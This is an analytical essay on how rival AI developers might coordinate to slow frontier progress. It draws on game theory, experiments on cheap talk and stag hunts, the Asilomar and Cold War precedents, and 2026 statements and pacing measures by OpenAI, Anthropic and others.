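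"Twice as fast" could also mean doubling either the rate of overall progress or the productivity of researchers. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving efficiency takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so Cotra estimates that the labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, and perhaps 10 times now that the easier discoveries have been made. A limit of two on researchers' productivity would therefore be much stricter than a limit of two on overall progress.

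### Where OpenAI and Anthropic differ

OpenAI has published more of its own figures. In September it reported that its researchers used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, and agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them. But someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't rise as fast as these numbers, because tasks that are hard to automate become the bottleneck. Agents' working hours are an input to research, so they don't directly measure the output that Anthropic's threshold concerns.

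The follow-up of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), groups the measures into inputs, process and outputs. One output measure is OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's published estimate for Anthropic uses an internal version of the same index. The two companies therefore already have similar measures, even if their scores are not directly comparable.

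Four days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should instead compare models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors where the company stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

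On this measure, OpenAI passed a doubling long ago. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This doesn't show how much OpenAI's research as a whole sped up, because perplexity covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages. That slow baseline makes the recent improvement look larger.

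Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because perplexity depends on the size of the units a model divides text into and on the data it learned from. OpenAI calculated its scores on text from its own codebase, which rivals can't use unless OpenAI shares it and which may resemble its models' training data. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish scores, starting with comparisons between its own models. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability but, according to Mowshowitz, has not named a specific alternative. Anthropic also had METR redact most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

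The companies also disagree about what a limit should restrict. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Anthropic's threshold and waiting period apply to the speed of progress. The leader has more reason to prefer a speed limit, because it could eventually reach any fixed level of capability by improving steadily. A laggard has more reason to prefer a limit on capability, because it could double its pace while catching up, and so exceed a speed limit, when it was still well below the capability limit.

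Neither company has committed to a number at which it would stop speeding up. Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning, and its 14-day wait applies at any speed. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop when it finds an unacceptable safety risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that they did not specify where it should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In December, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) described the two companies as sharing data while disagreeing on how to measure progress and when to slow down.

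### When an outsider can settle it by naming a number

A government, a standards body or an evaluator could name one limit and one way to measure it. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler, 2005) found that recommending an outcome can help people coordinate on it even when their interests conflict. In the experiment, each player wanted a different equilibrium, and a message from a third party with no power to enforce it made the recommended outcome more common.

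Whether recommending a limit is enough to get agreement depends on how much the less favoured developer still gains. Suppose each developer gets 10 if both adopt its preferred limit, and each gets 5 if they choose different limits and race. An outsider recommends B's preferred limit, which gives A 9. If A thinks B will otherwise adopt A's preferred limit, A should accept the recommendation when it is at least 56% sure that B will too. If the recommended limit gives A only 6, A has to be at least 83% sure. If it gives A less than 5, A would rather race than accept it, and no recommendation can make that limit an equilibrium.

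An outsider is therefore most useful when the companies disagree mainly about definitions. In the speed-up case, it could fix the baseline period, choose one version of the capability index and treat anything from about 1.8 upwards as a doubling, so that no company gains by arguing over a few hundredths. For perplexity, it could keep a common set of unpublished text and correct for how each model divides that text into tokens. Altman has noted that the companies already agreed with the White House to establish safety standards for their systems, which gives them an occasion to adopt such definitions. The outsider would do best to name a number before the companies know which of them it will restrict first. If several outsiders each named a different number, the companies would again have no agreed limit.

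Unequal stakes are a bigger obstacle between countries. Under a shared cap on capability, American developers would wait at the limit while Chinese developers caught up, even if everyone followed the rules. A US government that considered losing its lead worse than racing would reject the cap, no matter who proposed it. It would be more likely to accept a 60-day wait on both sides, which would preserve more of the lead but slow the race less.

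## Public statements and pledges

Developers that agree on a limit still need to believe that their rivals will keep to it. The cheapest way for a rival to encourage that belief is to say that it will. Game theorists call messages that are free to send and bind no one *cheap talk*. In the two-developer example, A will pace if a statement persuades it that B is at least 71% likely to pace, even though the statement changes no payoffs. Theorists disagree about whether cheap talk should persuade anyone.

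### When a promise is worth believing

The economist Joseph Farrell held that listeners should believe a statement of intent if it is *self-committing*, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed does best by carrying it out. In the running example, "I will pace" is self-committing because, if B believes A and paces, A gets 10 from pacing and only 8 from racing. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same promise is not self-committing because A would get 12 from racing while B paces.

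Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that this test is too weak. A promise should also be *self-signaling*, meaning that the speaker wants others to believe it only if it is true. The promise "I will pace" is not self-signaling. If A plans to pace, it gets 10 when B paces and 0 when B races. If A plans to race, it gets 8 when B paces and 5 when B races. A wants B to pace in both cases, so it will promise to pace whatever it plans to do, and B learns nothing from the promise.

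Farrell and Rabin (*Cheap Talk*, 1996) contrast this with two colleagues who want to eat together and must choose among three equally good restaurants. If one announces a restaurant, the other can believe it, because nobody planning to go elsewhere would want to name that restaurant. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument about the stag hunt but still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together.

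The value of A's promise to pace depends on when A decides what to do. If A has already decided to race, its promise is worthless, as Aumann says. But if A speaks before deciding and expects B to believe it, pacing is A's best choice. Farrell had made this distinction in 1988, though he admitted that matters are "rather unclear" in the second case.

Aumann's objection also assumes that nothing deters a developer from lying. Suppose B starts out 60% sure that A will pace. If A would promise restraint whatever it intended, a promise leaves B at 60%, and B races. But if B thinks that 40% of would-be racers would stay silent rather than lie, a promise raises B's estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 71%, which is just enough for B to pace. If B started at 30%, it would have to think that 83% of would-be racers would stay silent rather than lie.

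A developer's statement is more convincing if making it lowers the developer's own payoff. Suppose that B races unless A persuades it not to. If A will pace once B believes it, being believed raises A's payoff from 5 to 10. If A has already decided to race, being believed raises its payoff only from 5 to 8. A statement that lowered A's payoff by 4 would therefore be worth making only in the first case. The loss could also come later, as damage to A's reputation if it broke its word, provided the statement was specific enough for a breach to be clear.

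In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling (2009) explain the effect of talk through level-k reasoning. The most naive players act at random but say truthfully what they will do, since they see nothing to gain by lying. Players one level up believe what they hear and choose the best reply. A player at the next level can therefore announce that they will hunt stag, expect to be believed, and do so. Two players who reason at least this far always reach the better outcome if they can talk.

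On this account, talk can be useful even when one side has no reason to defect. In one of their games, the second player does better by cooperating whatever the first does. The first player gets 11 if both cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone and 10 if it defects, so it needs to be about 91% sure of the second player before it cooperates. The second player can provide that confidence by saying it will cooperate. Similarly, a developer so worried about AI that it would pace its development whatever others did should still say that it will.

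### What players do after they have talked

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let players announce their intentions before a stag hunt. If both players chose stag, they got 1,000 points each. A player who chose stag alone got nothing, and a player who chose hare got 800 regardless of the other's choice. Over the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players chose stag in none of the games without announcements, in 53% when one player made an announcement, and in 90% when both did. In *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, Crawford (1998) interprets this as the effect of reassurance, which a player who makes the only announcement does not receive.

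A hare hunter in this game gains nothing by misleading the other player, so the result doesn't settle the argument with Aumann. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared this game with a second one, in which a hare hunter got 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if the other player also hunted hare. The second game's payoffs have the same order as those in the running example. Students in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and in some sessions both players first announced a choice. Announcements raised the share of pairs in which both players hunted stag from 2% to 70% in the first game, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in the second.

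Players promised to hunt stag about as often in both games, but they kept the promise much more often in the first. When both players had promised stag, both hunted it in 137 of 148 cases in the first game and in 32 of 130 in the second. In the second game, talk also raised the share of mismatches, in which one player hunts stag alone, from 27% to 47%.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, got a very different result in Barcelona with three stag hunts to which Aumann's objection also applies. One player in each pair marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other. Both players then hunted stag 86% of the time, compared with 16% without messages. The figure fell to 38% when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message and both players knew this. Two of the six groups that played under this rule hunted stag almost throughout,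 and two soon settled on hare.

These are the shares of pairs that reached the better outcome:

| Experiment | Does a hare hunter gain if the other hunts stag? | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, first game | No | 2% | Not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, second game | Yes | 5.5% | Not tested | 18.5% |
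| Charness, message before choice | Yes | 16% | 86% | Not tested |
| Charness, choice before message | Yes | 16% | 38% | Not tested |

Payoffs can't explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. When Charness used the payoffs from the second Manchester game, 84% of pairs still reached the better outcome. Charness suggests that two simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret than one, that a handwritten slip may be more believable than a message on a screen, or that students in the two groups expected different things of their partners. Ellingsen and Östling cite a 2005 experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton in which one-way messages led to the better outcome 52% of the time and two-way messages only 34%, the reverse of what Cooper and colleagues found.

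Writing a promise down did not by itself make people keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a check, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, and about a tenth of those senders kept their promise. Both players cooperated in only 2% of the games.

Players can also use honest talk to agree on the worse outcome. In a third Manchester game, a hare hunter preferred the other player to hunt hare too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Only about half the announcements were for stag, and players settled on hare. Clark and colleagues suspect that few players wanted to risk hunting stag for 1,000 points when hunting hare together earned 900. Developers that expect to do almost as well in a race as under mutual restraint may not bother to propose restraint.

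Players who promised stag went on to choose it 45% of the time in the second Manchester game and 94% of the time in Barcelona. The developers' threshold of 71% falls between these rates. A rival that hears the heads of AI companies promise restraint should therefore pace if they keep their word as often as the Barcelona students did, but race if they keep it only as often as the Manchester students. Unlike the anonymous students, executives have reputations to protect. But they also order chips and plan training runs long before they speak, which makes them more like the senders who had already chosen.

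Competition law offers some evidence from outside the laboratory that talk can affect what competitors do. Farrell and Rabin discuss two firms, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. The proposal fails Aumann's test, because each firm wants the other to cut output regardless of its own plans. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages competitors from talking about prices, which would be unnecessary if such talk were always empty. Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

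### Who else has heard

Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Private assurances may not create common knowledge, even when they are sincere. Suppose A writes B a confidential letter saying that it will pace, and B will race unless it gets the letter. If A thinks there is only a 70% chance that B's leaders ever read it, A expects 7 from pacing and 7.1 from racing, so it races. Even if B has read and believed the letter, B will race too if it can guess that A has these doubts. A public statement reduces such doubts because A can see that B has heard it, and B can see that A knows this.

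Private assurances become unwieldy with more developers. Five developers would need 20 assurances, one from each company to each of the others, and no company would know what its rivals had told one another. In the five-developer example, each company paces only if at least three of its four rivals do, so its decision depends on what those rivals have heard from one another. Five public statements would tell every company what all the others had heard.

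Experiments show that publicity can make advice more effective. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, groups played a game in which the result depended largely on whoever made the least effort, then left advice for the players who replaced them. The new players were most likely to coordinate when the advice was both public and common knowledge. Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra distinguish these conditions in *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*. Advice is public if every new player receives all of it, and common knowledge if the experimenter also reads it aloud to the whole group.

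However, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, found that advice helped players coordinate even when each player knew it but it was not common knowledge. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, in some circumstances players coordinated more often when they knew the advice and knew that the others knew it than when it was common knowledge. A few confidential conversations between chief executives might therefore achieve more than the theory suggests.

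People rarely follow a poor proposal just because it is public. Crawford describes an experiment in which Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio publicly suggested an outcome to players who could not talk to each other. Coordination rose from 40% to 98% when the suggested outcome was efficient and treated both players alike. Players followed suggestions of inefficient outcomes only 17% to 25% of the time, and a suggestion that favoured one player 16% of the time.

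One silent participant can also undo the effect in a large group. Ellingsen and Östling quote a review by Camerer and Weber, who conclude that for large groups to do well when the lowest effort decides the result, "players must all send messages and have public knowledge of messages". If one player says nothing, the others can't predict what it will do, and their promises become less believable.

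### Recombinant DNA and the six-month pause

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Laboratories deferred these experiments until February 1975, when an international conference at Asilomar in California replaced the deferral with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

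In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused.

The two letters differed first in who signed them. Berg's co-signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique, and Berg had already postponed an experiment of this kind. They were announcing their own restraint as well as asking others for it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the 2023 letter, so the request came mostly from people who had no training run to stop. Musk signed it and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. This is the case that worried Aumann,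 whatever Musk's motives were, because anyone planning to race gains if the others pause.

The biologists also had much less to lose by waiting. A laboratory that waited might lose the credit for some discoveries, but it could continue most of its work, whereas the AI companies would have had to stop improving their main product. A smaller loss from being the only one to wait lowers the belief threshold, as the promise of 4 did in the two-developer example.

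The biologists also planned how to use the time. Their letter called for a conference to work out the hazards, and the conference took place seven months later. Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Amodei compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks even an extra year or two of studying current models would be worthwhile.

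Berg's letter was not quite cheap talk. Its signatories formed a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and much American biology depended on federal grants, so a laboratory that ignored the letter had reason to worry about its funding. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, we cannot tell which difference mattered most. But the 1974 letter had several features that should help, judging by the experiments and the threshold calculation, and the 2023 letter lacked most of them.

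### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the appeal of July 2026, came from inside the leading companies. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

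Before the letter, a researcher at one company might have suspected that colleagues elsewhere shared the same fears, but not known whether those colleagues were aware of each other's fears. Afterwards, anyone in the industry could look up who had signed it. The list of signatures makes the subject easier to raise, and is evidence that people at rival companies would prefer joint restraint to a race.

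The letter is weaker evidence that anyone would slow down. Its signatories ask the government to support work on tools for pacing, but none of them promises to do anything differently at work. Most don't set their company's pace, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. The letter also made it common knowledge that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A developer that had hoped its rivals might slow down first would have thought this less likely after reading that.

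### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, the heads of the companies spoke for themselves. Berkowitz gives the times, in US Eastern Time:

| Time | Speaker | Statement | Promise about the speaker's own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI companies must slow the growth of capabilities | To admit embedded evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
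| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | To admit evaluators too, reported within days |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay points to the right path, though the details need work | None |

The form of the September exchange was close to ideal because one person made a proposal and the other three publicly endorsed it the same day. Crawford reports that when two players disagree about which outcome they want, they coordinate 95% of the time if only one makes an announcement, but 55% if both do so at once. When players needed reassurance, Cooper and colleagues found in their experiment that it helped if everyone spoke. However, no Chinese developer joined the September exchange, and Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

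The content was less promising, because players in the experiments completed a sentence about what they intended to choose, whereas "we need to pace the frontier" describes what everyone ought to do. Clark and colleagues speculate that telling other players you want them to choose stag would have no effect in a game like their second one, because every player wants the others to choose stag, whatever it plans to do itself. Ellingsen and Östling likewise expect requests to reveal little about intentions. Amodei's plan leaves limits on the rate of progress to its second step, which depends on coordination across the industry and, in part, on government support. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which lets outsiders check a company's safety practices but doesn't slow it down.

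The speakers also had political reasons to say what they did. The US midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and a company with no intention of slowing down would have had the same reason to speak.

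David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made that suspicion explicit the same night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose the statements as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Asking for conduct to match the words is fair, but the dare is too strict a test of sincerity, because a sincere developer and a cynical one would both refuse to go first. In the running example, a developer that sees a 60% chance of its rival pacing should race, even if it would keep its side of a joint agreement.

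In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But if such an assurance would be enough for both to slow down, the game is a stag hunt.

Altman accepted part of Sacks's challenge. According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which makes it harder for the company to blame the law if it does nothing. He also said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a huge share sale costs far more than a tweet, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities. But a private company can develop AI as fast as a listed one, and it has fewer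 shareholders to answer to.

The statements may have cost the companies money. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the following week, and that both companies were preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Investors apparently thought the companies might mean what they said. But the fall also hurt companies that had promised nothing, so it doesn't help distinguish them from those that had.

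The companies can be judged by the test that Berg's letter passed, which is whether they have put off anything they were otherwise ready to do. By early December, the clearest example was Anthropic's delay of a single training run, announced eleven weeks after Amodei's essay. None of the four companies had broken its word, because none had said in September how much it would slow down or by when.

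## Moving first

A developer can also slow down without promising anything and let its rivals watch. Whether they follow depends on how much they can see and how easily the developer could speed up again.

### When the first move decides the second

Suppose A decides first in the two-developer example. If A visibly and irreversibly paces, B's best choice is to pace too, and if A races, B races. A is in effect choosing between payoffs of 10 and 5. Any earlier distrust between them doesn't matter, because B no longer has to guess what A will do.

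A does have to know what B wants. If racing alone is worth 12 to B instead of 8, B will race even if A has slowed down for good, and A will get 0. Racing first would give A 5 against either kind of rival, so A should lead only if there is at least a 50% chance that B prefers joint restraint to racing alone. That threshold is lower than 71%, and the chance may also be easier to judge because it depends on B's interests rather than B's guesses about A.

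If A moves first but B can't see the move, B still needs to be 71% sure that A is pacing, just as if they had decided at the same moment. A visible move that A can undo while B is deciding has the same weakness. A would keep pacing if it were sure that B would pace too, but it might go back to racing for fear that B would race, and B knows this.

Each developer would also rather go second. One that waits and then matches its rival gets at least 5, while one that goes first may end up with 0. If both wait, they race in the meantime.

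A small step reduces this risk. Suppose the race has ten equal stages, each worth a tenth of the payoffs, and A paces for the first stage while B races. If B joins by the end of that stage, both pace for the other nine and A finishes with 9. If B doesn't join, A goes back to racing and finishes with 4.5. Racing throughout would give A 5, so the step is worth taking if B has at least a one-in-nine chance of joining. This assumes that A's slow start doesn't leave it permanently behind. If an early lead grows, A loses more by taking the step, so B must be more likely to join for it to be worthwhile.

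### What a costly move can show

B has reason to join only if the step persuades it that A will continue. In the earlier example of a costly statement, being believed was worth 5 to a developer that would then pace but only 3 to one that would race anyway, so only the first would give up 4 to be believed. A single stage of pacing means giving up 0.5, which a developer planning to race would gladly do to slow its rival. Small steps are therefore safe but unconvincing, while a step big enough to convince B could badly hurt A if B ignores it.

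Some moves avoid this problem because they hurt an insincere developer more. A developer that intends to pace has less capabilities work for its researchers to do, so moving them to safety research might lower its payoff by 1. A developer that intends to race might lose 4 from the same transfer, more than it could gain by deceiving its rival. Cheap talk can't separate the two because talking doesn't itself lower either developer's payoff.

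Like a promise, a move can be useful without proving what a developer intends. If B starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that A intends to pace, and every developer with that intention would make the move, then seeing it is enough for B to pace, as long as no more than 40% of developers that intend to race would make it too.

### An AI race in the laboratory

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development, knowing the other's earlier choices. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the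 end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

A winner could lose everything in a setback. The risk was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

Players also earned a little in each round. Safe play earned 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe play earned 2.4 and 2. Unsafe play earned more whatever the opponent did, so a single round was not a stag hunt. Only the risk of a setback gave players a reason to play safe.

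The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses: players would choose safe development more often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% ceiling, and their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, 56% of choices were unsafe under both ceilings, and players' choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

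Unsafe play was higher, at 64%, in the group with the 10% ceiling. But the researchers added that ceiling after seeing the first results, so the group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 34% in the other two groups combined. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the ceilings made no statistically significant difference.

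Fernández Domingos and Han then explored what else might explain the choices of the 338 players in their main analysis. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy their opponents. The odds of unsafe play were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent played unsafe as after an opponent played safe. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after an opponent's safe choice would therefore have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. The odds of later unsafe play were also about a third higher for players who opened with an unsafe choice than for those who opened with a safe one.

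The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the first-round choice out of the model (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

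Even the evidence that players respond to their opponents is weaker than it looks. The researchers had preregistered a type of model that accounts for each pair's general level of unsafe play. In that type of model, the estimated effect was less than half as large and only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may reflect pairs in which both players took risks.

Exploratory findings like these can help researchers decide what to test next, but they can't show that one player's restraint causes another's, because nobody assigned the opponents' choices at random and both players were reacting to a shared history. A better test would pair people with opponents instructed to play safely for a fixed number of rounds from the start. If the patterns hold, a developer that moves first would make its rival more likely to develop safely, but it would also put itself behind,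 the position in which players were most tempted to give up on safety.

### Osgood's graduated concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a plan for this situation during the Cold War. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed that the United States reduce tension with the Soviet Union through a series of small concessions, without waiting for a treaty. He called the plan "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT.

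Under the plan, the first side announces its overall aim, then each step before taking it. It invites the other side to respond in kind, but takes the step on schedule even without a promise in return. Each step has to be clear, verifiable, and small enough that the country could still defend itself if the other side took advantage. The first side continues for a while even if it gets no response. It makes larger concessions if the other side reciprocates, but resists firmly if the other side exploits them.

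These rules address most of the weaknesses of a first move. Small steps limit the loss, and checking lets the other side see them. A developer that continues without a reply gives up more, so a series of steps is more convincing than any one of them. Announcing the steps in advance makes it harder for the other side to mistake a deliberate concession for a change that would have happened anyway.

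### Three Cold War cases

President John F. Kennedy came close to following the plan in 1963. On 10 June he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. The Soviet press printed his speech in full. Ten days later, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the idea of a ban that left out underground tests, which his government had rejected the year before. The two governments and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the theory behind such concessions and thought the events largely supported it.

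There are other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with the West. Both countries had also completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, so Kennedy's promise gave up little he needed at the time. The speech may well have affected the timing, since Khrushchev changed his position within a month. But it did not end the arms race, and both countries kept testing underground.

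The fastest exchange came in 1991. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The previous treaty on strategic weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

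But by then the weapons had lost much of their value to both sides. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved that July, and many short-range weapons had no sensible targets left. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also raised fears about who would control the Soviet arsenal. Each side might have withdrawn many of the weapons whatever the other did, in which case Bush's announcement mainly helped them act quickly. The exchange included no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised.

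In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was suspending nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just completed a series of tests, while the Americans were about to begin one. The United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed that autumn. By then, President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to stop for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries observed a moratorium that lasted almost three years but ended badly in 1961.

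On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It set off more than fifty devices in just over two months, including the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Soviet scientists had done much of the preparation while the moratorium was still in force. In March 1962, Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

The Soviet Union may have resumed testing because the moratorium was easy to leave and let a country prepare in secret. But its relations with the West had also deteriorated badly by then. The Soviet Union had shot down an American spy plane in 1960, France had begun testing the same year, and the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961. Inspections might have revealed the preparations without removing Khrushchev's reasons for testing.

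Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, but preparations were much easier to hide. AI development is more like the preparations. In 1963 and 1991, the first mover gave up something it had little immediate use for, while frontier developers would give up work on their main product. The cases suggest that two sides can exchange concessions quickly when both already have reasons to, but they offer little evidence that a first move can create those reasons.

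### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be half the lead of a company that was three months ahead.

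Less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it would delay training a new model. According to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, the company would wait longer if the work was not good enough by January. It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects, after transferring dozens from its core capabilities teams in previous months. These transfers may be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than the delay, because a company that was secretly racing would be hurt more by losing those people.

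The delay will do little to slow AI progress directly. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so when pretraining starts in January, it can use any better methods the researchers have found in the meantime.

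Anthropic's other new measure is the experimental 14-day wait. The forecasters estimate that keeping to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. They also see value in practising the method. The wait could be more useful than the delay as a first move, because Anthropic would repeat it with each new frontier model and a rival could adopt the same rule.

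How much rivals can learn about Anthropic's intentions from the delay depends on how much Anthropic gave up, which outsiders can't easily find out. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could help settle such questions if rivals believed their reports.

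A third reader thought Anthropic would not fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because faking one would lose the public's trust for very little gain. That makes the delay more likely to be genuine, but weaker evidence about the future, because a company that planned to race at the end would have the same reason to behave well now. If a rival began with even odds that Anthropic would pace, the delay should change its decision only if it thinks at most 40% of companies planning to race would have delayed in Anthropic's position.

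The delay met Osgood's standards in being small and not depending on a reply. But Amodei announced it only after it had begun, outsiders could not check it, and the essay's main request was for legislation. Osgood would also have invited rivals to respond, for example by holding back their next training runs until the same date.

### How rivals responded

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collects what other AI leaders said around the time of Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements included a matching delay. Two days was hardly enough time to reorganise a training schedule, but it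 was enough to announce an intention to delay. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Altman had promised, within hours, to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. That promise was specific and did not require OpenAI to slow down.

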